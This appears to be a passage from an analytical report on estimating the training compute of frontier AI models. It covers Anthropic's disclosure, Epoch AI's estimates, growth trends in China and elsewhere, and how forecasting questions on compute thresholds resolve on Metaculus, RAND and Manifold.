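Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had estimated in this way that Anthropic's Opus 4 series started with about 3e26 FLOP. He explains the estimate in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He inferred about 650 billion active parameters from the margins he expected Anthropic to earn and an assumption that its chips ran at 60–70% of their limits when serving users. He also assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, so the formula gives 6 × 120 × (6.5e11)² = 3.0e26 FLOP.

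Anthropic supplied none of those inputs. If the company's chips ran less efficiently than Nesov assumed, each answer would cost more to produce, so a smaller model could explain the same price. A later disclosure by Anthropic gave him reason to think this had happened.

### Comparisons with other models

Developers sometimes state a model's training compute as a fraction of another model's. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used "40% of the compute of GPT-4". If GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 used 8.4e24 FLOP. Any error in the GPT-4 figure carries over to this estimate, and Inflection may itself have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

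Epoch AI recorded 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5 rather than 8.4e24. Inflection had directly reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the previous model, Inflection-2, and Epoch assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute because it did better on a range of tests. That argument is weak, because Epoch declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro on the ground that later models can do more with less compute. Inflection-2.5 could have used 8.4e24 FLOP and still beaten its predecessor. The choice determines whether the model appears on a list of models with at least 1e25 FLOP, though both figures are at least four times the threshold of 10% of GPT-4's compute.

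If Inflection-2.5 used 1.0e25 FLOP and the stated ratio is right, GPT-4 used 2.5e25 FLOP. This is within the range other evidence allows, so the ratio doesn't seriously conflict with the figure reported directly for Inflection-2.

Estimates based on comparisons between one company's models are even less precise. For Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had used 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP. Opus 4 was larger and almost certainly used more, so Epoch guessed 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP and recorded 1.5e26, which it labels "Speculative". The ranking of the two models is fairly reliable, but the size of the difference is mostly a guess.

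Video models lack standard tests, so Epoch compared them by how much people liked their output. Meta had reported slightly under 1e25 FLOP for its Movie Gen model. People rated OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 higher, and both companies had more than enough chips for a training run that large, so Epoch concluded that both models probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP.

A model's quality alone would have been a poor guide to its training compute. The image generator Recraft V3 was near the top of its leaderboards in mid-2025, but its developer probably lacked the resources for a training run of 1e25 FLOP. Epoch listed no image models above that threshold. Besides the models it listed, Epoch found 22 others, across all types, that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

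### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for deciding when to slow down. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models, all measured on the same text.

Loss falls predictably as compute rises, so the published losses might be used to estimate the compute that OpenAI keeps secret. GPT-3.5 used an estimated 2.6e24 FLOP and GPT-4 an estimated 2.1e25, about eight times as much, and GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is a further 0.034 lower. If loss keeps falling in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, GPT-4.5 used about 5e25 FLOP, or between 4e25 and 7e25 allowing for rounding in the published losses.

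That is close to the 6.4e25 in Epoch's list and far below the hardware estimate of 2.6e26. But the agreement is weak evidence, because loss and test scores both measure how good the model is. If OpenAI got less from the extra compute than the earlier trend implied, both estimates would be too low. Fitting a straight line probably makes the underestimate worse, since loss curves flatten as they approach the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

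For models from 2026, inferring compute from loss using the old trend would probably produce the opposite error, greatly overstating their compute. Radar Digital reports an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If compute alone were responsible, its growth would have had to speed up just as much, turning a fivefold yearly increase into at least a 600-fold one, which is impossible. Better algorithms or data must therefore account for most of the fall.

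The method is also hard to apply across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so a Claude model with a loss of 0.85 would not necessarily predict text better than an OpenAI model with 0.87.

### Anthropic's 1e26 disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan gave a rare upper limit on the company's training compute, writing in a post that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, repeated the claim the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

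McCandlish's limit of 1e26 covers most Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". At least some leading models are therefore below 1e26, but the largest need not be, because Anthropic sells models in several sizes and the smaller ones count towards that majority. backslashN had summarised the limit as covering Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part", and Nesov corrected this by pointing to McCandlish's wording. Nesov thought that the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 1e26, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

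backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so it is broader than the many outside estimates that cover only pre-training. If a model's total is below 1e26, its pre-training compute is lower still. It is less clear how Anthropic counts inherited compute. Nesov suspects that it continues pre-training existing models to make new versions, and that it may have trained Opus 4.8 partly on the outputs of a larger model. Leaving out the compute used for the earlier training or the larger model would make the count lower.

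Outside estimates are comparable only if they cover the same models. Epoch's estimate of 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4 is above the limit, but Anthropic released it in 2025, so the estimate doesn't contradict the disclosure. The estimate of nearly 1e27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is at least ten times what most 2026 Claude models used. This doesn't show that OpenAI used ten times as much compute as Anthropic for its best model, because Anthropic's best model may be one of the exceptions.

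Nesov's estimate of 3e26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series is a better test, since he took the disclosure to mean that several of its later versions were below 1e26. He cut the active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion and the tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. Each change roughly halves the estimate, so the formula now gives 7.3e25 FLOP, about a quarter of the original figure. The new estimate isn't independent confirmation, because he adjusted his assumptions to fit the limit.

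Anthropic's statement deserves considerable weight because it comes from people who know the real figures, but they also had reasons to publicise it. A low figure makes Anthropic look efficient, and McCandlish was arguing that regulators should lower their compute threshold from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP. But he said that change could bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation and affect it more than most other developers, and publishing the limit gave competitors useful information.

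When a developer gives only an upper limit for unnamed Claude models, any model it covers is far below RAND's 1e27 threshold, but a forecaster can't tell from the limit alone whether it covers a particular model. The limit also sets no minimum, so a model "below 1e26" could have used anything from a small fraction of the 10% threshold to 48 times that threshold.

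## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

Suppose a group of developers has done a largest training run of $C_0$ FLOP, and its largest runs grow by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years, its largest run will be $C_0 \times g^t$. Setting this equal to a threshold $T$ and solving for $t$ gives a first estimate of the crossing date:

$t = \frac{\ln(T/C_0)}{\ln g}$

If the threshold is ten times the compute of the largest run so far, ln(T/C₀) is 2.30. At fivefold growth a year, ln g is 1.61, so the largest run reaches the threshold in 1.43 years, or about 17 months. At 2.9-fold growth, it takes 26 months.

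An error in C₀ moves the forecast date by the same amount no matter how far away the threshold is. If the true C₀ is double the estimate, the crossing comes five months earlier than forecast at 5x a year and eight months earlier at 2.9x. An error in the growth rate matters more for distant thresholds. The two rates give dates nine months apart for a tenfold gap, but almost 18 months apart for a hundredfold gap.

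### Growth rates in China and elsewhere

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At those rates, closing a tenfold gap could take 15 to 20 months.

Chinese developers have scaled up more slowly than developers elsewhere. Using data from January 2025, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 2.9x a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8x a year elsewhere. The comparison covered the language models in each group that were among the ten largest models when released, 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere. At 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level others had already reached, which implies a compute gap of about 2.9², or 8.4x.

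The Chinese rate depends on how Epoch fits the line. Using only the largest model at each date gives 3.1x a year in China and 4.2x elsewhere. Allowing a sudden jump in the Chinese figures in April 2021 gives 3.5x a year after the jump and cuts the two-year lag to about 18 months. Epoch preferred the fit without a jump because the two matched the data almost equally well. For a question about the first model to cross a threshold, the rate for the largest model is the closest match, but it is estimated from very few models.

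### The China question as of May 2023

To apply the formula to the 10% question, a forecaster in May 2023 needed a baseline for China. One well-documented candidate was Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, released in August 2022 and trained with about 3.1e23 FLOP. The threshold of 2.1e24 FLOP was 6.7 times higher. The table gives the predicted crossing dates for several growth rates. The August 2022 column counts growth from GLM-130B's release, and the May 2023 column assumes that Chinese labs had made no progress between that release and the question's opening.

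| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Crossing, counted from August 2022 | Crossing, counted from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9x | Ten largest Chinese models | May 2024 | March 2025 |
| 3.1x | Largest Chinese model only | April 2024 | February 2025 |
| 3.5x | Chinese fit with a jump | February 2024 | December 2024 |
| 5x | Frontier models worldwide | October 2023 | August 2024 |

The top row's May 2024 matches Metaculus's resolution of 28 May 2024, but Epoch calculated the 2.9x rate in 2025, from data that included the models forecasters were trying to predict. In 2023, a forecaster would more likely have used a worldwide rate. At 4x a year, which *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) still used in April 2024, the formula gives December 2023 or October 2024, depending on the starting date. The community's median of 3 July 2024 falls between the two. It is probably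 the final median, so it may also reflect almost a year of news that was unavailable in May 2023.

*Compute-intensive models*, a 2025 snapshot of the Epoch database, gives a much higher baseline of 3.9e24 FLOP for SenseChat, which the Hong Kong company SenseTime announced in April 2023. If that figure is right, SenseTime had passed the threshold seven weeks before the question opened, and the formula gives a negative time.

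The SenseChat estimate is very uncertain, and Epoch labels it Speculative. One calculation assumes that SenseTime used its entire system of 27,000 GPUs for 30 days at 30% utilization. Another starts from the model's 180 billion parameters and assumes 20 training tokens for each. Both give 3.9e24 FLOP, but their agreement is weak evidence because both rest on guesses. GLM-130B had used only about three tokens per parameter, and at that ratio SenseChat would have taken 6e23 FLOP. If Chinese labs' training compute had grown 2.9x a year from 6e23 FLOP in April 2023, it would have crossed the threshold in June 2024.

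The baseline therefore matters more here than the growth rate. The middle half of the community's forecast covered 250 days, during which compute growing at 2.9x a year would roughly double, but plausible estimates of SenseChat's training compute alone differ by a factor of six. Unless forecasters had better information about Chinese labs, their range was too narrow.

### Delays between training, release and estimate

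Epoch's growth trends use publication dates, so they already include the usual delay between training and release. A forecaster who adds that delay again will predict a date that is too late. If the question is about when training finished, the forecaster has to subtract the delay, which was about seven months for GPT-4.

The delay between a model's release and a public estimate of its compute matters if the question can't resolve without one. Tamay's question on GPT-4's training compute resolved seven months after the model's release. Zhipu AI released GLM-4 in January 2024, and Epoch's estimate of 1.2e25 FLOP combines a guess of 200 billion parameters with a figure of ten trillion tokens, which outsiders didn't have until a paper came out about five months later, in June. That estimate is also well above the 10% threshold, so 28 May 2024 may not have been the right answer.

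Rahman and colleagues at Epoch described an automated news search covering 15 languages besides English, five each month, meant to find any model within three months of its release. Even after a model is found, its compute may be hard to estimate. Their 2024 dataset had 81 models confirmed to be above 1e23 FLOP and another 86 that might have been but lacked confirmed training details.

Late additions to the database can also make recent growth appear to slow. Kumar and Manning fitted their model without 2024 data because the database runs a few months behind. Epoch AI noticed that its count of notable models with known compute had fallen since 2021, but in a year-old copy of the database the decline began even earlier. Some of the apparent decline had disappeared as staff added older models.

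### Uneven growth at the frontier

Even when the growth rate is about right, the predicted date can be wrong because developers release record-sized models only occasionally. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the top models would pass 1e26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing 4x annually. The largest model in Epoch's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 with an estimated 5e25 FLOP. At 4x a year, compute doubles every six months, so a model should have passed 1e26 FLOP around June 2024.

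The first model above 1e26 was Grok 3, in February 2025, eight months after that date. It used over nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, so growth between the two was more than 6x a year. The forecast was too early even though it assumed slower growth than occurred, because by Epoch's estimates nobody released a model of the right size in between. Forecasters should therefore assign substantial probability to later dates than the formula gives.

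Growth in the largest known run has since been much slower. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's threshold of 1e27 is twice the estimated compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025. At 5x a year, a developer would have crossed it by about December 2025. In October 2026, the largest published estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, was just under 1e27. That is about 48 times GPT-4's compute, which implies growth of about 3x a year over roughly three and a half years. Epoch's 5x rate comes from a line fitted to the five largest models at each date since 2020, so it can stay high for some time after growth in the largest run slows. Larger runs may also exist that outsiders don't know about.

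One reason for slower growth is that companies have other uses for their chips. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that labs were using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods. A lab that can improve its models this way may delay a very large run, even if it has enough chips for one.

Training compute may also grow more slowly once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020, but it expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without the increase in training time, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x, and a tenfold gap would take 22 months to close. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

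Chip supply may eventually limit how fast the leading labs can add compute. Epoch AI points out that these labs have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do forever. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on chip production. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, and at that rate closing a tenfold gap would take 30 months.

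It helps to check whether a country's developers have enough chips to cross the threshold at all. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The report puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, which makes Horinger equivalent to about 105,000. At 40% utilization, which may be generous for Huawei's chips, the whole site could perform 1e26 operations in four weeks. A lack of chips therefore no longer rules out a Chinese training run of that size, although Huawei may not want to use the whole site for one model.

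Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 11.6 months for China to follow the West past 1e26, about half the two-year lag that Epoch's Chinese trend implied in January 2025. Forecasting closed that month, before Grok 3 came out, so forecasters couldn't use the lag's actual starting date.

### Projecting the number of models

Regulators often need to know how many models will exceed a threshold, as well as when the first one will. Epoch AI projects this from six inputs. Three of them determine the compute of the largest run each year: investment in its hardware, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, these grow by about 3x, 1.3x and 1.13x a year, which multiply to 4.4x. Epoch chose the investment growth to match its compute trend of 4.6x a year, and the small difference comes from rounding. Because of that choice, splitting the growth into three parts provides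 no independent evidence that the trend will continue.

The other inputs are the total number of notable models released each year, the number near the frontier (above 10% of the largest run) and the historical spread of compute between large and small models. Epoch adjusts this spread to fit the expected number near the frontier, draws each year's models from it at random, and counts those above the threshold. The table shows the inputs that vary between Epoch's three scenarios, followed by the results.

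| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch originally assumed $300 billion of hardware in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. It lowered both after calculating that training all the projected models would need too much electricity. Even the reduced median figure implies about 50 gigawatts in 2030, roughly half the total Epoch expected AI data centres to have by then.

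In the first few years, the number of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP depends mainly on how many developers keep up with the leader. By 2030, 1e26 FLOP is an ordinary amount of training compute for a notable model, so the count depends much more on the total number of models.

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1x a year. This rate is an average of 3.4x, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3x, from past growth in Epoch's data, with three times as much weight on the lower rate. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model usually gets between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

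In a typical simulation by Kumar and Manning, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90% of the training compute, and those in the next factor of ten receive about 9%. Kumar and Manning then fill each size range with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out. They project a median of 165 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 1e26 FLOP (45 to 148).

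The two projections nearly agree at first. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median number of models above 1e26 FLOP is 24, and Epoch's is about 30. But Epoch's median reaches 80 by 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's does.

Actual counts support the projection for 1e25 better than the one for 1e26. In a list whose newest entries date from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 1e25 and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Kumar and Manning had projected 45 by the end of 2025, with an interval of 32 to 64. They put the count at about 24 at the end of 2024, so reaching 33 roughly half a year later was close to the pace needed for 45.

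For 1e26, the same list includes only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.5 (using its hardware estimate) brings the total to five. The true number is probably higher, because many models from 2026 have no published estimate. But Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 1e26, which rules out some of the most likely candidates. The median projections of 24 and 30 for the end of 2026 therefore look too high, and Epoch's conservative figure of 10 looks more realistic.

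Both groups tested their methods on earlier years, but Epoch's test was stricter. Epoch used data up to a cut-off to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. Predictions made two years ahead were off by 5 models on average, and those made five years ahead by 8.5. Errors of that size matter little for a count in the hundreds but a lot for a new threshold that only a few models have passed.

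Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained all 24 historical counts they checked. This is limited evidence that the model forecasts well, because the counts came from 2020 to 2023 and they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. Two or three of the 24 counts would normally fall outside well-calibrated 90% intervals, so these intervals may be too wide, but the counts are too closely related to prove it.

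### How past forecasts turned out

The community forecast on Tamay's GPT-4 question was 1.3e25 FLOP, and the question was resolved using 2.1e25. At 5x a year, compute grows by that difference in less than four months. The forecast may also have been right, since *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, which includes it.

The median forecast on the 10% question was 36 days late. At 2.9x a year, compute grows by only 11% in that time, and nobody in 2023 could estimate Chinese training runs that precisely, so some of the accuracy must have been luck. Despite its low baseline score, the community forecast received a peer score of 13.4 from Metaculus, which means it did better than individual participants typically did.

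Forecasts of training cost provide another test, because cost largely determines how much compute a developer can use. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts made predictions over four months. One question was about the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports median forecasts of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts.

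Gemini Ultra was still the largest released model at the end of 2024, by Epoch's estimates. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, its compute would have cost about $70 million. By this rough measure, the experts' forecast was close and the superforecasters' was about half the correct amount. But Grok 3, released seven weeks after the deadline, would have cost about $650 million at the same price, so both forecasts would have been far too low if the deadline had been slightly later.

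The forecasters also didn't know that OpenAI had secretly finished training GPT-4 about two months before they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 used 54 to 60 million A100-hours. At $1 an hour, that would have cost $54 million to $60 million, about as much as the experts expected the largest experiment to cost in 2024.

Some of the forecasters' reasons for expecting low spending now look wrong. One team thought that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another expected a shortage of data to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. According to the leak, GPT-4 had about 26 times as many parameters. Forecasters who expected higher spending cited competition between wealthy companies, which turned out to be a better basis for a forecast.

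In the tournament, superforecasters' longer-range forecasts implied that spending on the largest experiment would grow by about 6–11% a year from 2024 to 2050, and experts' forecasts implied about 6–20%. *Trends in AI* puts recent growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, or 250%. The forecasts for 2050 could still be right if spending levels off, but the growth rates they implied were far too low for the first few years.

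These results are very weak evidence of how well people can forecast training compute. Only 14 people forecast the 10% question and 43 the GPT-4 question, so a few active participants could have moved either median. Some forecasts also never receive a score, such as those on the 1e26 question that Metaculus annulled in January 2025.

The community's success on the 10% question is only weak evidence of good calibration, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters see the answer fall in the middle half of their forecast only half the time. It would take roughly 40 independent questions to distinguish them from an overconfident group whose middle half contained the answer 30% of the time. Compute questions aren't independent, because most rely on the same growth trends and database. If Epoch's estimates for Chinese models were systematically too high, for example, forecasters could be wrong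 about many questions at once.

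## Resolving a question when no official figure exists

Most frontier developers don't publish a FLOP count, so the criteria for a compute question have to name a substitute. The question of whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027 has one of the most complete public procedures for choosing one.

### RAND's order of sources

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs that question, accepts a developer's own statement of how much compute it used over any outside estimate. If the developer gives no figure, RAND uses Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch has stopped publishing estimates by then, RAND's staff will consult experts or other research organisations.

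Starting with the developer makes sense because only the developer has the records, but it can be unclear what counts as a direct statement. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4e24 FLOP, while Epoch recorded 1.0e25. Under RAND's order of sources, a question with a threshold of 1e25 would resolve No if Inflection's remark counts as a direct statement of training compute, and Yes otherwise. A developer may also count compute differently from Epoch, for example by leaving out post-training, and RAND's criteria don't specify which count to use.

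RAND sets no limit on how long it will wait for Epoch to estimate the training compute of a model released without a figure. A model published in May 2027 could therefore leave the question unresolved well past its deadline. Waiting for a better answer is reasonable, but if RAND stated a cut-off, forecasters would know how long they might have to wait for a score.

The fallback to experts applies only if Epoch stops producing estimates altogether, so it doesn't cover a case where Epoch declines to estimate a particular model. On the list of 33 models that Epoch AI believes exceeded 1e25 FLOP, eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Epoch judged a future model to be "probably above 1e27" without giving a specific figure, forecasters who sorted the database by compute, as RAND suggests, would not find it. RAND would then have to decide whether that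 judgement counts as an estimate.

Both of RAND's country filters could also miss a Google model, because Rahman and colleagues classed Google DeepMind's models as multinational after DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI team in April 2023.

According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus probability of reaching the threshold in December 2025 was 81% for a US entity and 55% for a non-US one. Neither had a qualifying estimate by October 2026. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is half the threshold, and the newer estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just below it.

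The 55% for non-US developers looks high. The largest figure on Epoch's list for a developer based wholly outside the United States is 3.6e25 FLOP, for GLM-4-Plus, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2024. The threshold is 28 times higher. At China's trend of 2.9x a year, a Chinese model would reach it around October 2027, four months after the deadline. At the faster fitted rate of 3.5x a year, it would do so in late April 2027, shortly before the deadline.

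### Councils, news reports and Epoch's latest method

Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* uses a looser procedure. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that need stronger safeguards. The market resolves after the first credible report of such a model's training compute. If traders reasonably disagree about whether a report is credible, the market's creator will hold a one-week poll. If they disagree about how to estimate the compute, the creator will follow the method in Epoch's most recent report on training compute as closely as practical.

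If a question resolves by Epoch's latest method, it benefits from improvements to that method, but forecasters can't know in advance what the method will be. For example, in April 2024, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch kept models without confirmed training details in a separate table and gave no compute estimate for Claude 3. Epoch later began estimating compute from test scores, with a typical error of about a factor of two, and its list now gives Claude 3 Opus 1.6e25 FLOP. A question about Claude 3 Opus's compute could have been resolved only under the later method.

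The ASL-3 market also shows that an agreed method can't resolve a question without a compute figure. In November 2025, its creator decided that Claude Opus 4.5 qualified more clearly than earlier models and planned to count it as the first to qualify, but kept the market open until someone published a FLOP count. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP, but that doesn't resolve the question because Opus 4.5 came out in 2025.

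This market's answers are sensibly spaced, roughly half an order of magnitude apart (1e25, 3e25, 1e26 and so on). Two analysts who estimated 8e25 and 1.2e26 would both choose 1e26 as the nearest option, but they would give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 1e26.

A resolution council doesn't have to wait for a published figure, because its members can make their own best estimate of the largest training run on a chosen date. They can also weigh a leaked chip count against a model's price, or discount a figure that rests on guesses. But the members won't necessarily know more than the forecasters, who then have to predict the council's judgement as well as the training run. For a threshold question, the criteria should also specify how sure the council must be that the threshold has been crossed. A council that resolves Yes whenever a crossing is more likely than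 not may do so much earlier than one that requires 95% confidence.

Barnett's markets on Chinese training runs resolve based on credible news reports, which can give a different answer from Epoch's data. His Manifold market on a run above 1e25 FLOP had a deadline at the start of 2025. Epoch now estimates that GLM-4, released in January 2024, used 1.2e25 FLOP, so a question about a Chinese developer would resolve Yes under RAND's order of sources. Barnett's criteria required someone to report both the run's location and a valid compute calculation before the deadline. Nobody outside Zhipu could have made a well-supported calculation for GLM-4 until the company published the model's token count in June 2024.

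Compute reporting easily goes out of date. The background text of Barnett's market lists GPT-3, at 3,640 petaFLOP-days (3.1e23 FLOP), as the largest training run reported as of 2023, but details Google published in 2022 showed that PaLM used eight times as much. A petaFLOP-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

A question writer can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about the estimate itself. One Metaculus question, with 89 forecasters, asks for the "highest estimated computation" used in large training runs by various years. Because the question says "estimated", forecasters are predicting a published number. They learn less about the true amount of compute, but the question can resolve even if nobody finds out what that amount was.

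### Annulled, ambiguous and pending questions

On 20 January 2025, almost a year before the deadline, Metaculus annulled its question on whether the US government would "deem" a model to have used 1e26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the reporting order the same day. The link between the two is inferred from the matching date rather than a stated reason, but it is likely because the revocation removed the obvious way for the government to make such a finding.

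Metaculus could have left the question open and resolved it No if no agency had made a finding by the deadline. That would have been expensive for the forecasters, who had given Yes a 90% chance. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's baseline score is

$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$

where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who held 90% throughout would have earned 85 points for a Yes and lost 232 for a No. Annulment was probably fairer, since most people had presumably set out to forecast compute and not whether the order would survive. But the question's wording did make the government's decision part of the forecast.

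Metaculus has also resolved two questions about the same number differently. Barnett (2022) asked for GPT-4's training compute in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*. The community forecast was 3.89 billion petaFLOP, or 3.9e24 FLOP, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 1 January 2025. Fifteen months earlier, it had used Epoch's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP to resolve Tamay's question. The resolutions most likely differ because the two questions accepted different kinds of evidence.

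Either decision is defensible. OpenAI never disclosed the figure, and Epoch AI grades its own estimate only "Low-precision", so a strict administrator could reasonably call the answer unknown. But resolving Barnett's question as Ambiguous left the worse of the two forecasts out of the community's scored record. Measured against Epoch's estimate, the 24 forecasters on Barnett's question were too low by a factor of 5.4, while those on Tamay's were too low by a factor of only 1.6.

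Metaculus closed forecasting on 2 January 2025 for its question about how many months China will trail the West in passing 1e26 FLOP, but in November 2025 it still listed the question as awaiting resolution. By Epoch's estimates, the West passed the threshold in February 2025 with Grok 3. The largest estimate for a Chinese model on Epoch's list is about a third of the threshold, though the list's newest entries date from mid-2025.

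Even the starting date is uncertain. Epoch estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP from its test scores. Given the typical error of that method, there is roughly a 12% chance that GPT-4o used more than 1e26 FLOP. If it did, the gap would be nine months longer than if counted from Grok 3, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

The resolution date is also too early. Forecasters could assign probability to a gap of more than 60 months, but Metaculus plans to resolve the question on 2 January 2030, less than 59 months after Grok 3's release. If no Chinese model has crossed the threshold by then, the administrators will know that the gap is at least 58 months, but they will have to wait another six weeks to learn whether it is over 60.

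### What it costs to ignore uncertainty

RAND ignores Epoch's confidence labels when it resolves the 1e27 question, even if the label is "Unknown". This makes the question easy to settle, but it means a guess counts the same as a measurement.

The cost is easy to calculate if errors follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it. Epoch's labels give 90% intervals, which leave 5% of the probability on each side. The chance that a model's true compute exceeds a threshold is then

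$P = \Phi\left(1.645 \times \frac{\log_{10}(E/T)}{\log_{10} F}\right)$

Here *E* is the estimate, *T* is the threshold and *F* is the label's factor (3 for Confident, 10 for Likely and about 31 for Speculative). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A normal distribution's 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of its mean.

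The estimate for Qwen2-72B is 3.0e24 FLOP, which is 1.43 times the 10% threshold of 2.1e24 FLOP. The base-10 logarithm of 1.43 is 0.155. With a Confident label, *F* is 3 and its logarithm is 0.477, so the number inside the brackets is 0.53 and the probability is 70%. The table lists the results for other estimates and labels.

| Estimate (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 2.1e24 if Confident | If Likely | If Speculative |
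|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0e24 | 13% | 30% | 36% |
| 2.1e24 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.0e24 | 70% | 60% | 57% |
| 1.2e25 | over 99% | 89% | 80% |

A rule that ignores labels counts all three entries in the 3.0e24 row as crossings. If the estimate is Speculative, that result has a 43% chance of being wrong. The rule also counts a Speculative estimate of 1.0e24 as falling short, although the model has more than a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold.

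These probabilities are accurate only if the labels are. Alibaba published Qwen2-72B's parameter and training token counts, so the chance that it crossed the 2.1e24 FLOP threshold is close to 100%, far above the 70% in the table. The calculation also ignores what forecasters know about other models. If most Chinese models of the time used well under 2.1e24 FLOP, an uncertain estimate just above that threshold is more likely to be too high than too low.

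The same arithmetic applies to the 1e27 question. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9e26, the chance that the model exceeded 1e27 is between 44% and 48%, depending on the label, but RAND's rule would still count it as falling short. For Grok 4, estimated at 5e26, the chance is between 15% and 37%. Grok 4 came out before the question opened, so this is also the chance that RAND would have to void the question if xAI credibly published the true figure.

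Date questions can also resolve too early, because the first estimate above the threshold settles them. Suppose five Chinese labs each train a model with 1.5e24 FLOP, below the threshold of 2.1e24. With errors typical of the Confident rating, each estimate has a 31% chance of exceeding it. If the errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one estimate does, which would resolve the question even though no lab had crossed the threshold. The risk would be smaller, but would not disappear, if the errors tended to go the same way, perhaps because one team made all the estimates.

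A stricter rule could require 95% confidence. Under the log-normal assumption, the estimate must then exceed the threshold by the label's full factor. For the 10% line, it would have to be at least 6.3e24 FLOP if Confident, 2.1e25 if Likely and 6.5e25 if Speculative. This rule would delay resolution, because Chinese compute, growing 2.9x a year, takes just over a year to grow by a factor of 3. It would also exclude a well-documented model such as Qwen2-72B, even though the model's published details leave almost no doubt that it crossed the line.

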